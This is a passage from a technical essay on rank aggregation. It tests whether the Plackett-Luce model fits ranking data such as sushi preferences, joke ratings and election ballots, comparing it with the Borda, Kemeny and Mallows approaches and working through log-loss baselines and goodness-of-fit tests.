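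Khetan and Oh conclude that most of the methods perform about equally well, with the footrule as the exception. They add that none of the methods necessarily maximises this correlation. The Kemeny ranking maximises it by definition, so the scores measure how close each method comes to Kemeny.

The footrule result is hard to believe. A correlation of 0.079 means that the group ranking disagrees with the average person on 20.7 of the 45 pairs, compared with 22.5 for a random order. Li, Mazumdar and Milenkovic (2017), in *Efficient Rank Aggregation via Lehmer Codes*, ran footrule aggregation on the same 5,000 rankings and got 15.61 pairs, a correlation of about 0.306. Their best method, an approximation to Kemeny, got 15.39, or about 0.316. In Khetan and Oh's table, the footrule also gets worse as the sample grows tenfold, and does better when half of each ranking is erased than when the rankings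 are complete. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation, and the footrule probably performs about as well as the other methods.

The scores differ slightly with the weighting. The two methods that count every pick equally score 0.309, and the two that count every pair equally score 0.315. The gap is about 0.14 pairs per person. A group ranking loses that much by reversing a single pair on which 57% of people agree, or several pairs on which people are more evenly split.

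If the model were true, both kinds of method would converge on the worth order. With 5,000 ballots, they could plausibly disagree only about near ties, where the majority is within a percentage point or two of 50%. Reversing one such pair worsens the result by about 0.03 pairs, so the gap would require around five reversals. The gap is therefore some evidence against the model, although it would be unwise to rely heavily on the third decimal place of a table with a suspect column.

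The results for the shortened rankings are harder to interpret because Khetan and Oh don't specify whether they scored the methods against the complete or the shortened rankings, or how Borda treated the unordered items. If they used the complete rankings, the fall from 0.309 to 0.217 counts against the model, because top-five lists from 5,000 people should be enough to recover the worth order. If they used the shortened ones, much of the fall may come from having fewer pairs to agree on, but that wouldn't explain Borda's lead of 0.078 in the top-five row.

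A low correlation may mean only that people differ a lot, which the model allows, so the correlation does not measure fit. The original 60 voters follow the model exactly, yet the correlation between their ballots and the worth order is 0.34.

### Six hundred ballots

An electorate whose votes don't follow the model can score much higher. Suppose 600 people vote as follows. The last column gives the expected counts under the maximum likelihood estimate, with worths of about 0.526 for A, 0.411 for B and 0.064 for C.

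| Ranking | Ballots | Expected under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 300 | 273 |
| ACB | 0 | 42 |
| BAC | 200 | 220 |
| BCA | 0 | 27 |
| CAB | 50 | 21 |
| CBA | 50 | 17 |

Every method gives the order A, B, C. Under plurality, A has 300 first places, B has 200 and C has 100. Under the Borda count, their average positions are 1.58, 1.75 and 2.67. A beats B by 350 to 250, and both beat C by 500 to 100, so Copeland gives the same order. Kemeny does too, with 450 pairwise disagreements against 550 for the runner-up, BAC. The footrule also gives this order. The correlation between this group ranking and the ballots is 0.50, well above the 0.34 for the electorate that follows the model.

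Yet the model is plainly false here. Twice as many people put B first as put C first, so under the model, those who put A first should split 2 to 1 between B and C for second place. All 300 of them put B second. Everyone ranks C either first or last, but the fitted model predicts 69 ballots with C in the middle. It also predicts only 38 ballots with C first, when there are 100. These errors would carry over into any prediction about individual voters and would show up in a log loss.

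An analyst who ran Khetan and Oh's comparison on these ballots would find perfect agreement among the methods and a respectable correlation, but no sign that ballots were missing.

### Recovering the model's own answer

In their remaining experiments, Khetan and Oh compared the errors of data-driven rank-breaking and the method of moments. For sushi, they fitted the Plackett-Luce model to all 5,000 complete rankings by maximum likelihood and treated the fitted utilities as the truth. They then hid part of each ranking, ran both estimators on the rest, and recorded the squared distance from those utilities. In one version, they kept the top six places in order and varied the number of people. In another, they used 1,000 people and varied how many places they kept. They averaged each result over 1,000 repetitions. Data-driven rank-breaking had the smaller error, and its group ranking was closer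 to the reference ranking.

The joke experiment has the same design. Khetan and Oh sorted each Jester user's ratings into a ranking, estimated worths for the 100 jokes from all the rankings, and kept ten randomly chosen places per user, leaving the jokes between those places unordered. They also varied the number of places in a further run. Data-driven rank-breaking again came closer to the reference. It also came closer on the 5,738 complete ballots from the American Psychological Association, where they kept three randomly chosen places.

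Khetan and Oh seem to have mixed two releases of the Jester jokes data. They describe more than 4.1 million ratings from 48,483 users who rated 72.6 jokes each on average, but that would make only 3.5 million ratings. Elsewhere they use 73,421 rankings, which is the number of users in the public file with 4.1 million ratings. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect which estimator performed best, but it makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

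The larger difficulty is that the error is measured against the worths that maximum likelihood would return from the full data. Any set of rankings with enough overlap in who beats whom has best-fitting worths, even if the rankings look nothing like the model. A small error therefore means only that an estimator came close to the full-data fit, which is useful to someone who has already decided to use the model and has only partial rankings. This result is about efficiency and would look much the same whether or not people's taste in jokes followed the model.

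Khetan and Oh took the sushi design from Azari Soufiani and colleagues, who had compared the method of moments with full breaking to maximum likelihood. On artificial rankings drawn from the Plackett-Luce model, the method of moments matched maximum likelihood in squared error and did slightly better on the order of the items. On the sushi data it did worse on both. Azari Soufiani and colleagues attribute this to the model not fitting the sushi data well. Two consistent estimators must converge on the same worths only if the model is true, so there is no reason to expect the method of moments to approach the maximum likelihood answer on data that do not fit the model.

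This reasoning is sound, and it makes the comparison of estimators a rough test of the model. The test is rough because some of the lag would appear even if the model were true. The reference is itself a maximum likelihood estimate from 5,000 people, with its own sampling error, so maximum likelihood on a subsample has an advantage in reproducing it. Azari Soufiani and colleagues did not calculate how much of the lag this advantage explains.

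Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting*, also used the 5,000 sushi rankings, but took the Borda ranking of the full data as the truth. They drew small batches of people, kept seven of the ten kinds of sushi at random from each ranking, and used each method to estimate the top three. The Borda count made fewer mistakes than an estimator based on the Plackett-Luce model. The researchers write that they had expected this because real data are unlikely to follow the model.

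They may be right about the data, but the experiment is poor evidence for it because the methods were scored against a Borda ranking, which favoured Borda. Their simulations also give some reason for caution. When they added random noise to the Plackett-Luce probabilities, all the methods got worse, but how they compared with one another hardly changed, so a departure from the model, at least of this unstructured kind, did not give Borda the advantage.

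### Fifty against fifty

When the model is badly wrong, maximum likelihood can give the highest worth to an item that none of the aggregation methods puts alone at the top. Suppose 50 people rank ABC and 50 rank CBA, as in the discussion of peaks. B gets the highest worth, although nobody put it first. The Borda count ties all three items because each has an average position of 2, and Copeland and Kemeny can't separate them either. Plurality ties A and C and puts B last, and the footrule selects either ABC or CBA.

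To see where B's fitted worth of $\sqrt{2}$ comes from, set the worths of A and C to 1, since the ballots treat them alike, and write $b$ for the worth of B. B is everyone's second pick, so it has 100 stage wins. The fitted model must expect the same number. At the first stage, each of the 100 people picks B with probability $b/(b+2)$. At the second stage, B is still available to all of them, alongside one rival of worth 1, so each picks it with probability $b/(b+1)$. Hence

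$$100\,\frac{b}{b+2} + 100\,\frac{b}{b+1} = 100.$$

Dividing by 100 and multiplying out gives $2b^2 + 3b = b^2 + 3b + 2$, so $b^2 = 2$ and $b = \sqrt{2}$. The predicted share of first places for B is $\sqrt{2}/(2+\sqrt{2}) = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%.

Nobody picks B first on these ballots, but everybody picks it once their favourite is removed. The model can't reproduce this pattern because it uses a single worth for B at both stages. The fitted worth gives B a 41% chance of being picked at the first stage and a 59% chance at the second. These add up to one expected win per person, which matches the ballots.

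Other ways of fitting the same model give different results. The method of moments with full breaking uses only the pairwise shares, which are all one half, so it gives B a worth of 1 and ties the three items, as Borda does. Data-driven rank-breaking gives B's second-stage wins a weight of 1 and its first-stage losses a weight of one half, so B beats each rival by 50 to 25 in weighted comparisons and has a worth of 2. B's predicted share of first places is 33%, 41% or 50%, depending on the estimator.

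All three estimators would agree in a large sample if the model were true. Here they would differ however many people voted, as long as the camps remained equal. Khetan and Oh's experiments measure error as distance from the maximum likelihood estimate. By that measure, the method of moments and data-driven rank-breaking would have equal error, because their utilities for B are equally far above and below the maximum likelihood value. But the maximum likelihood estimate itself gives B 41% of the first places, when B has none.

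### How often the methods agree in practice

Real electorates are seldom so evenly divided. Regenwetter and colleagues (2007) gave their study of association elections the title *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*. A much larger collection gives an idea of how common such consensus is. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (2023), recounted 521 single-seat elections, 452 of them political and the other 69 mostly in trade unions. They looked only at who won, under five methods:

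- plurality;
- the Borda count;
- Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest Borda points;
- instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places;
- Condorcet's method, which elects a candidate who beats every other in pairwise comparisons.

All the methods chose the same winner in 85.4% of the elections, and a Condorcet winner existed in 99.0%. Borda agreed with Condorcet in 94.8% of cases and with plurality in 89.4%. Plurality and Borda agreed in only 76.8% of the union elections, which had fewer voters.

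These rates are high partly for reasons unrelated to how people rank. In the 430 sets of ballots where Calia and colleagues checked how many candidates voters listed, 41.8% of voters listed a single candidate and 26.4% filled in the whole ballot. If everyone listed one candidate, the methods would always agree. The collection also includes races with little competition, such as the 2020 Democratic primary in Hawaii, where Joe Biden's last rival withdrew before voting ended. Finally, methods agree more easily on a winner than on a whole ranking. For example, the 600 ballots above would count as full agreement.

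Disagreements are potentially more informative, because under the model the methods can differ only by chance. Some are small enough to be due to chance. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 election, James Bray won under instant runoff, plurality and Condorcet, but another candidate had more Borda points, by 39,518 to 39,424. With 13,318 voters, a gap of 94 points is well within sampling error, so this election is not a good reason to reject the model. The other candidate also appeared on about 200 more ballots, and candidates get no points from ballots that leave them off.

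No single set of worths can account for the ballots in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Kurt Wright was ranked first on 2,953 ballots and Andy Montroll on 2,063. Under the model, Wright must then have the greater worth, apart from sampling error, and should also beat Montroll in a pairwise comparison. Instead, Montroll ranked above Wright on 4,597 ballots and below him on 3,668. Incomplete ballots can't explain this result. First places total 8,980, so about 715 voters listed neither man, and Montroll would still have won the comparison if all of them had preferred Wright. Instant runoff elected a third candidate, Bob Kiss.

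A smaller example comes from baseball, where 30 writers voted on the 2016 Cy Young Award for the best pitcher in the American League. Justin Verlander got 14 first-place votes and nobody else got more than eight, but Rick Porcello ranked above Verlander on all 16 of the other ballots and won. At least eight of those 16 writers put a third pitcher first. Under the model, their odds of ranking Verlander above Porcello should match the two pitchers' odds of being placed first, which favoured Verlander by at least 14 to 8. The chance that all eight would rank Porcello higher is then about one in 3,000. Calia and colleagues wonder whether some writers ranked Verlander lower for tactical reasons, but they found no evidence of it. They picked this vote as a curiosity from 77 sets of award ballots, so the small probability is less striking than it looks. All the methods agreed in 72 of the 77.

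Aggregation methods also come out close together on jokes. Li and colleagues took the 14,116 Jester users who had rated all 100 jokes and sorted their ratings into rankings. In samples of 5,000 users, the best approximation to Kemeny disagreed with the average user on 1,922 of the 4,950 pairs of jokes, and the footrule on 1,937. Wang, Huzhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-To-Ensemble by Contextual Rank Aggregation in E-Commerce*, ran the Borda count and Copeland's method on the same group of users. Borda disagreed with the average user on 38.68% of pairs and Copeland on 38.67%, a difference of less than one pair. (Their sushi results are less trustworthy, because they put disagreement at about 43% where Li and colleagues found 34% on the same rankings.)

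Two methods can score almost equally and still produce different lists. With 100 jokes there are many near ties, and reordering them barely changes the score. The two studies show that the choice among the aggregation methods they compared matters little for this measure, but neither fitted the Plackett-Luce model, so they don't show how its ranking would compare.

*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem* (Wang, Alfaro and Bengs, 2025) could easily mislead on this point. It reports that scoring methods such as Borda and Copeland did well and "probabilistic" ones did badly. The task was to predict a ranking, with ties allowed, from the features of a case. The researchers used the same decision trees throughout and changed only the method that combined the rankings at the end. Across 15 artificial and two real datasets, Borda and Copeland were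 statistically indistinguishable from the best method, whether none, 30% or 60% of the labels were hidden.

The probabilistic methods in the experiment were four Markov chains, which rank items by how often a random walk visits them, and maximal lotteries, which come from game theory. The experiment did not include the Plackett-Luce model among these methods. The artificial datasets also started out as classification problems, so most of the rankings did not come from people expressing a preference.

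## Turning aggregation methods into fair baselines

For the 600 ballots that put C either first or last, the Borda count and the fitted Plackett-Luce model both return the order A, B, C, but the model also gives a probability for each of the six possible ballots. The usual score for those probabilities is the log loss, which is the average of −ln p over the ballots, where p is the probability the model gave to each ballot. Borda has no log loss because it returns only an order. If we treated that order as a forecast that every voter submits ABC, every other ballot would have probability zero, and a single dissenting voter would make the log loss infinite, however sensible the group ranking is.

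An analyst can make the comparison fair in two ways. The first is to keep only the model's order of items by worth and compare it with the group ranking, which addresses the group question. The second is to add probabilities to the group ranking and compare log losses, which addresses the individual question.

### Comparing only the orders

To compare the orders the methods produce, the analyst holds out some rankers, uses each method to compute a group ranking from the rest, and measures how far each group ranking is from the rankings of the held-out rankers.

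The winner can depend on the measure of distance. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (2001), Dwork, Kumar and colleagues write that what counts as better "depends on what distance measure we strive to optimize". The Kemeny ranking minimises total Kendall distance by definition, and footrule aggregation minimises the total of absolute differences in position. The Borda count minimises the total of squared differences, which takes a line of algebra to see. Let $r_i$ be item $i$'s position on a ballot and $\rho_i$ its position in the group ranking. Then

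$$\sum_i (r_i - \rho_i)^2 = \sum_i r_i^2 + \sum_i \rho_i^2 - 2\sum_i r_i \rho_i.$$

The first two sums are the same for every order, because the positions are always 1 to $m$. Averaged over ballots, the last sum is largest when the items are ordered by average position, best first, which is the Borda order. Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, point out that statisticians have known this since 1978, but that later work kept searching for the best order by computer.

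Young describes an example that the Marquis de Condorcet devised in the 1780s to attack Borda's method, in *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994). Eighty-one voters rank three candidates:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 30 |
| Peter, Jack, Paul | 1 |
| Paul, Peter, Jack | 29 |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 10 |
| Jack, Peter, Paul | 10 |
| Jack, Paul, Peter | 1 |

Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Kemeny puts Peter first. Borda puts Paul first, because Paul's average position is 1.65 and Peter's is 1.75. Condorcet thought this absurd. The distances don't settle the argument:

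| Total distance to the 81 ballots | Peter, Paul, Jack | Paul, Peter, Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 73 | 74 |
| Absolute differences | 144 | 128 |
| Squared differences | 188 | 172 |

Borda's order has the smaller absolute differences here, but in other cases Kemeny's does. If 60 people rank ABC and 50 rank BCA, the order A, B, C has a smaller total Kendall distance and smaller absolute differences than B, A, C, but larger squared differences.

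If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, the worth order minimises all three distances in a large enough sample, so the choice of distance matters only when the model is wrong or there are few ballots. When the model is wrong, it is at a disadvantage on all three, because maximum likelihood optimises a different objective. A fair comparison therefore reports all three distances.

Dwork and colleagues cite a theorem that the footrule distance between two rankings is at least their Kendall distance and at most twice it. The ranking from footrule aggregation therefore has at most twice the total Kendall distance of Kemeny's ranking. This bound is of little use when tastes vary as much as they do in the sushi data, where even a random order averages less than twice the distance of the best one.

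The comparison also needs confidence intervals. Suppose the two orders of Peter, Paul and Jack had come from other people's rankings, and the 81 voters were held out. Both orders are tested on the same voters, so the analyst should calculate the difference in distance for each voter and then average these differences. The average difference is 0.01 in Peter's favour by Kendall distance, with a standard error of 0.11. It is 0.20 in Paul's favour by the other two distances, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.26. None of these differences exceeds its standard error, so 81 voters are too few to choose between the orders by any of the three distances.

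### A probability model around a group ranking

The Mallows model adds probabilities to a group ranking. It places a central ranking $\rho$ in the middle and makes other rankings less likely the further they lie from it:

$$P(r) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(r,\rho)}}{Z(\phi)}, \qquad 0 < \phi \le 1,$$

where $d$ is the Kendall distance. At $\phi = 1$ every order is equally likely. As $\phi$ approaches 0, nearly everyone submits the central ranking.

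The normalising constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding up $\phi^{d}$ over every order would be slow for long lists, but there is a shortcut through an account of the model that Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) use in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. Build a ballot by inserting the items one at a time, in the order of the central ranking. The item in central place $\ell$ either goes below all the earlier items or jumps over $k$ of them, which creates $k$ disagreements and multiplies the weight by $\phi^k$. Since $k$ can be anything from 0 to $\ell - 1$, and each insertion is free of the others,

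$$Z(\phi) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{m} \left(1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{\ell-1}\right).$$

For three items this is $(1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)$.

For any $\phi$ below 1, the most likely centre is the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to the ballots, which is the Kemeny ranking. The maximum-likelihood $\phi$ is then the one at which the expected distance from the centre equals the average observed distance. With long lists, the hard part is finding the centre, and a poorly chosen one makes the baseline too easy to beat. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms for finding the Kemeny ranking, and found that the best approach depends on whether consensus among the rankers is strong, weak or absent.

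An analyst could put the Borda order at the centre instead, but a model based on Kendall distance would then score Borda by Kemeny's measure. A fairer comparison gives each method a Mallows model with its own distance, using squared rank differences for Borda and absolute rank differences for the footrule. Crispino and colleagues developed the squared version. Its $Z$ has no product formula, and summing over all orders becomes impractical beyond about 11 items, so they approximate $Z$ for longer lists. *MSmix* (2024) describes software that fits the model this way.

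The choice of distance can affect how well a model fits real rankings. Crispino and colleagues fitted five kinds of mixture model to 130 students' rankings of seven sports, four based on different distances and one on Plackett-Luce. The mixture based on squared differences fit best, and the Plackett-Luce mixture came fourth.

### Scoring on people left out

A model can score well on the ballots used to fit it simply because it has many parameters. Cross-validation guards against this by scoring each ranker's ballot with a model that wasn't fitted to it. The analyst randomly divides the rankers into, say, five groups, fits each model to four of them, and records the log loss for each ballot in the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each group left out in turn, then averages the scores across all rankers to get the held-out log loss.

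The data have to be divided into training and test sets by person. If some of a person's pairwise preferences were used for fitting and the rest for testing, a flexible model could learn that person's tastes from the first group and use them to predict the rest. The analyst must also recompute everything within each fit, including the group ranking at the centre of the Mallows model. As with distances, the analyst should calculate the standard error for comparing two models from the difference in their losses for each ranker.

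A log loss is hard to interpret without reference points. One is the loss of the uniform distribution over rankings of $m$ items, which is $\log m!$, or 1.792 for three items and 15.10 for ten. A model with a higher loss predicts rankings worse than treating them all as equally likely.

This check exposes a problem in a published comparison. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) reports a held-out log loss on the sushi data of 14.24 for Plackett-Luce and 22.23 for Mallows. It acknowledges that Mallows, as fitted, did worse than uniform. But the Mallows model includes the uniform distribution as the case $\phi = 1$, so a proper fit to 4,000 rankings could hardly score seven points worse than uniform, even with a bad centre. The estimate of $\phi$ is probably wrong. Using the average distance of 15.39 pairs that Li and colleagues found for their best order, the best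 $\phi$ is about 0.785 and the log loss is about 14.27. This reduces Plackett-Luce's lead over Mallows from eight points to about 0.03.

The other reference point is the best attainable score, which is the expected log loss of the true probabilities and equals the entropy of the population's rankings. With few items, the observed frequencies of the orders can be used to estimate it. Scoring these frequencies on the ballots they came from gives a figure that is slightly too low, because they also fit the chance variation in the sample. For the psychologists' 5,738 complete ballots and 120 possible orders, the expected error is only about 0.01. Scoring the frequencies on held-out ballots gives a figure that is too high, so the two scores roughly bracket the true value. For the held-out score, the analyst must first add a small count to every order, or a single ranking absent from the other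 ballots would make the loss infinite.

The method fails for ten kinds of sushi, where nearly every ranking is unique. The observed frequencies have a loss of about 8.5 on their own ballots, close to the logarithm of 5,000, which reflects the sample size far more than people's tastes. The analyst can only fit more flexible models and use the lowest held-out loss among them as an upper bound on the lowest attainable loss, apart from sampling error. How far the attainable loss lies below that bound remains unknown.

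### Scoring the 600 ballots

The 600 ballots are simple enough to score by hand. The calculation uses the same ballots for fitting and scoring, which lowers the losses by only a few thousandths because there are so few parameters.

For the Mallows model, the centre is ABC. The 200 BAC ballots each have one disagreement with it, the 50 CAB ballots have two and the 50 CBA ballots have three. The average distance is therefore (200 + 100 + 150)/600 = 0.75, which gives $\phi \approx 0.402$ and $Z \approx 2.191$. The log loss is $-0.75 \log \phi + \log Z = 0.684 + 0.784 = 1.468$.

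Voters cast four kinds of ballot, ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA, in shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12. The Plackett-Luce model gives these ballots probabilities of 0.455, 0.366, 0.036 and 0.028, so its average negative log-likelihood per ballot is 1.304. Using the observed shares as the probabilities gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\log 3 + \tfrac{1}{6}\log 12 = 1.127$.

| Source of the probabilities | Log loss per ballot |
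|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 1.792 |
| Mallows model centred on ABC | 1.468 |
| Plackett-Luce model | 1.304 |
| Observed frequencies | 1.127 |

Plackett-Luce beats Mallows by 0.164 per ballot, with a standard error of 0.017. The whole advantage comes from the BAC voters. ACB and BAC are both one swap away from ABC, so Mallows has to give them equal probability. It predicts 110 ballots for each, but nobody chose ACB and 200 people chose BAC. Plackett-Luce can give A and B similar strengths and C a much lower one, so it predicts 42 ACB ballots and 220 BAC ballots.

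The model is still wrong, although comparing it only with Mallows would not show this. It covers only 73% of the distance from the uniform score to the score of the observed frequencies, and the remaining gap of 0.177 is far too large to be due to chance with 600 ballots and six possible orders.

Plackett-Luce's advantage over Mallows also depends on which version of Mallows is used. Plackett-Luce still wins when Mallows uses squared differences (log loss 1.473) or absolute differences (1.426). But a Mallows model has only one free parameter besides its centre, while Plackett-Luce has two here. Crispino and colleagues describe a generalised Mallows model with a separate concentration for each place in the ranking, which gives it two free parameters for three items. Its log loss on these ballots is 1.300, level with Plackett-Luce (a difference of 0.004, with a standard error of 0.02). The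 advantage over the plain Mallows model therefore gives no particular support to Luce's choice axiom, because a model that breaks the axiom does equally well with as many parameters.

### Voting rules as maximum likelihood estimates

The Kemeny ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate of a Mallows model's centre. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet, who supposed that there is a correct ranking and that a voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the other pairs. Young works through Condorcet's example of 60 voters whose majorities form a cycle. A is above B on 33 ballots and B is above C on 42, but A is above C on only 25. If ABC is correct, the voters made 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 correct judgments and 80 errors, which has probability proportional to $p^{100}(1-p)^{80}$. If BCA is correct, they made 104 correct judgments, more than for any other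 order, so BCA is the most likely ranking for every $p$ above one half. In general, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which is the Kemeny ranking. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a single voter's judgments can also form a cycle. Kahng and colleagues note that discarding such cycles and drawing again gives exactly the Mallows model, with $\phi = (1-p)/p$.

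Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, take a voting rule and ask whether it gives the maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model. They require voters to be independent and to share the same noise distribution, since otherwise every rule trivially qualifies. The likelihoods of separate sets of ballots then multiply, so an outcome that is most likely for each of two sets must also be most likely for the combined set.

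Instant runoff fails this test as a way of choosing a winner. Suppose 3 people vote CAB, 4 vote ABC and 6 vote BAC. C drops out and A beats B by 7 to 6. A also wins in a second group of 13 that casts the same votes with B and C swapped. When the groups are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A drops out first, a result no noise model can produce. Copeland's method and three other rules based on majorities (Bucklin, maximin and ranked pairs) also fail the test, both for winners and for whole rankings. Plurality and Borda pass for both.

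A later theorem in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, by Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, explains the pattern. It concerns rules that treat all items alike and return a whole ranking. Such a rule is a maximum likelihood estimate exactly when each ballot gives every possible group ranking a score and the ranking with the highest total wins. Raising 2 to the power of the score and dividing by a constant gives the probability model. If the score is minus a distance, this is the Mallows formula with that distance, so the theorem covers Kemeny and the footrule directly. For Borda, the paper's construction works out to the Mallows model with squared differences. Instant runoff's full ranking qualifies only if the number of voters is limited, because its noise model otherwise needs some probabilities to be infinitely smaller than others. Copeland has no such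 model, so an analyst who wants to score its ranking must use another method's distance.

A voting rule can have a noise model that describes the voters badly. For the 600 ballots, ABC is the most likely centre at every $\phi$ below 1, even at $\phi = 0.05$, where the model's log loss of 2.35 is worse than the uniform distribution's. The theory also began with Condorcet's view, summarised by Young (1995) in *Optimal Voting Rules*, that voters would agree on the best choice if they made no errors of judgment. That may suit a jury, but disliking sea urchin is not an error of judgment. In *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani’s Success?*, a study of New York's 2025 mayoral primary, Pearce, Lipman and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that justifies a voting rule must, like any other model, fit the ballots before anyone draws inferences from it.

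Pearce and colleagues also state that no known voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimate of a Plackett-Luce model. Sorting items by fitted worth could also be called a rule, so the statement concerns rules already defined in other ways. Borda comes closest because it ranks items in the same order as worths fitted to pooled pairwise comparisons, but that fit does not use the model's likelihood for whole ballots. Therefore, no familiar aggregation method can stand in for the Plackett-Luce model the way Kemeny can for the Mallows model.

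### Reading the two comparisons together

Each comparison can come out in several ways, and the combination matters more than either result alone.

| Worth order on left-out rankers | Log loss of Plackett-Luce | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the other methods | Close to the best attainable | The group ranking and the probabilities are both usable |
| Level with the other methods | Better than Mallows but well short of the best attainable | The group ranking is usable but the probabilities are wrong, as with the 600 ballots |
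| Level with the other methods | No better than Mallows | The group ranking is usable, but separate worths predict ballots no better than a central order and a single $\phi$ |
| Behind on at least one distance by more than chance | Short of the best attainable | The model is wrong, and its errors have reached the group ranking |

If the sample is large, doing worse on one distance is enough to count against the model. It makes the group ranking bad only if the analyst cares about that distance.

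The worth order could also come out ahead, most likely when there are few rankers and the model is nearly right, because maximum likelihood then makes better use of the ballots than the aggregation methods do. If the worth order clearly trails in a large sample while the log loss matches the best attainable score, the analyst should check the calculation for a mistake, since accurate probabilities would have put the items in the right order.

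## Formal tests of fit

A gap between the Plackett-Luce model's log loss and the best attainable score could be due to chance. A formal test of fit compares a statistic that measures the discrepancy with its null distribution, which describes how the statistic would vary from sample to sample if people ranked according to the model. The p-value is the share of the null distribution at or above the observed statistic.

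### Counting every ranking

The oldest test compares the observed count $O_r$ of each ranking with the count $E_r$ expected under the fitted model:

$$X^2 = \sum_r \frac{(O_r - E_r)^2}{E_r}.$$

For the 600 ballots that put C either first or last, the sum has six terms.

| Ranking | Ballots | Expected | Contribution to $X^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 300 | 273 | 2.6 |
| ACB | 0 | 42 | 42.3 |
| BAC | 200 | 220 | 1.8 |
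| BCA | 0 | 27 | 26.6 |
| CAB | 50 | 21 | 38.1 |
| CBA | 50 | 17 | 66.2 |

The total, $X^2$, is about 178. The model imposes three restrictions on rankings of three items, so if it were true, $X^2$ would follow a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom in a large sample. It would average 3 and exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. The p-value for 178 is below $10^{-37}$. The two most common rankings in the table contribute almost nothing to the total, so nearly all of the misfit comes from the other four.

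The likelihood-ratio statistic, $2\sum_r O_r \log(O_r/E_r)$, has the same null distribution and is about 213 for these ballots. It equals twice the number of ballots times the gap in log loss between the model and the observed frequencies. That gap was 0.177.

With only three items, a small sample can be enough to detect misfit. For the altered electorate of 60 voters, every count differs from its expected value by five, $X^2$ is 20.8, and the p-value is about one in 9,000.

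### Too many rankings to count

With ten kinds of sushi, the sum runs over 3,628,800 rankings, and 5,000 ballots give an average expected count of 0.0014. The chi-square approximation needs reasonably large expected counts (a common rule of thumb is at least five), so it is unreliable here. One ballot with an expected count of 0.00001 adds about 100,000 to $X^2$. The chi-square distribution for this case has a standard deviation of about 2,700, so that ballot alone would seem to refute the model, even though a few such ballots will occur under the model if enough rankings are that rare. The likelihood-ratio statistic, by contrast, is roughly 57,000, far below the chi-square mean of 3.6 million, so the fit looks implausibly good.

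*Remarkable properties for diagnostics and inference of ranking data modelling* (Mollica and Tardella, 2022) traces the usual advice to a 1983 paper by Cohen and Mallows, who recommended counting whole rankings only when there are fewer than five items. The psychologists' election has plenty of complete ballots for each possible order, so that limit is stricter than necessary for an election of its size.

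Simulation can replace the faulty null distribution. The analyst fits the model, draws perhaps 1,000 artificial samples of the same size from it, refits the model to each one and calculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose statistic is at least as large as the real sample's. Refitting matters because the real expected counts come from worths fitted to the same ballots, which makes the discrepancy smaller. Without refitting, the test rejects the model too rarely.

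This corrects the false alarm rate but does not make $X^2$ more informative. When nearly every ballot is unique, $X^2$ depends mostly on the few ballots with the rarest rankings and may miss a large, systematic misfit elsewhere.

### Checks on summaries

To handle longer lists, Cohen and Mallows grouped the rankings by an important feature and compared observed and expected counts for the groups. They used the Kendall distance from the most likely ranking and the number of people who rank one item above another. Later work added the number of times each item is ranked first and the number of times it lands in each place.

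Which failures a test can find depends largely on how it summarizes the rankings. For the 600 ballots, the pairwise counts look tolerable: A beats B on 350 ballots against 337 expected, A beats C on 500 against 535, and B beats C on 500 against 520. The first-place counts fit much worse, because the model predicts far too few first places for C.

For the altered electorate of 60, both the first places and the full table of positions match the model exactly, so a test on either has a statistic of zero. The misfit appears only in the pairwise counts and in how second choices depend on first choices, so a model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

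Pairwise counts overlap because each voter contributes to all of them, and counts of positions overlap too. Test statistics based on either kind of count therefore don't follow the standard chi-square distribution, so their distributions also have to be simulated.

Simulating from one set of fitted worths treats those worths as known. A posterior predictive check allows for uncertainty about them. The analyst uses the ballots to update a prior distribution for the worths, then repeats three steps many times: draw a set of worths from the updated distribution, simulate a sample of ballots from them, and measure how far the real and simulated ballots each lie from what those worths predict. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated ballots lie at least as far away as the real ones.

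Mollica and Tardella (2015), in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, used this check with first places and pairwise counts. They tried it on simulated rankings of six items from a mixture of four Plackett-Luce groups. The p-values rose with the number of groups fitted and levelled off near 0.5 at four.

That value of 0.5 illustrates the method's main weakness. When the model is true, an ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but these p-values cluster around 0.5 because the method uses the same ballots to fit the model and to test it. A threshold of 0.05 therefore produces fewer than 5% false alarms, but it misses more real failures than it would with ordinary p-values.

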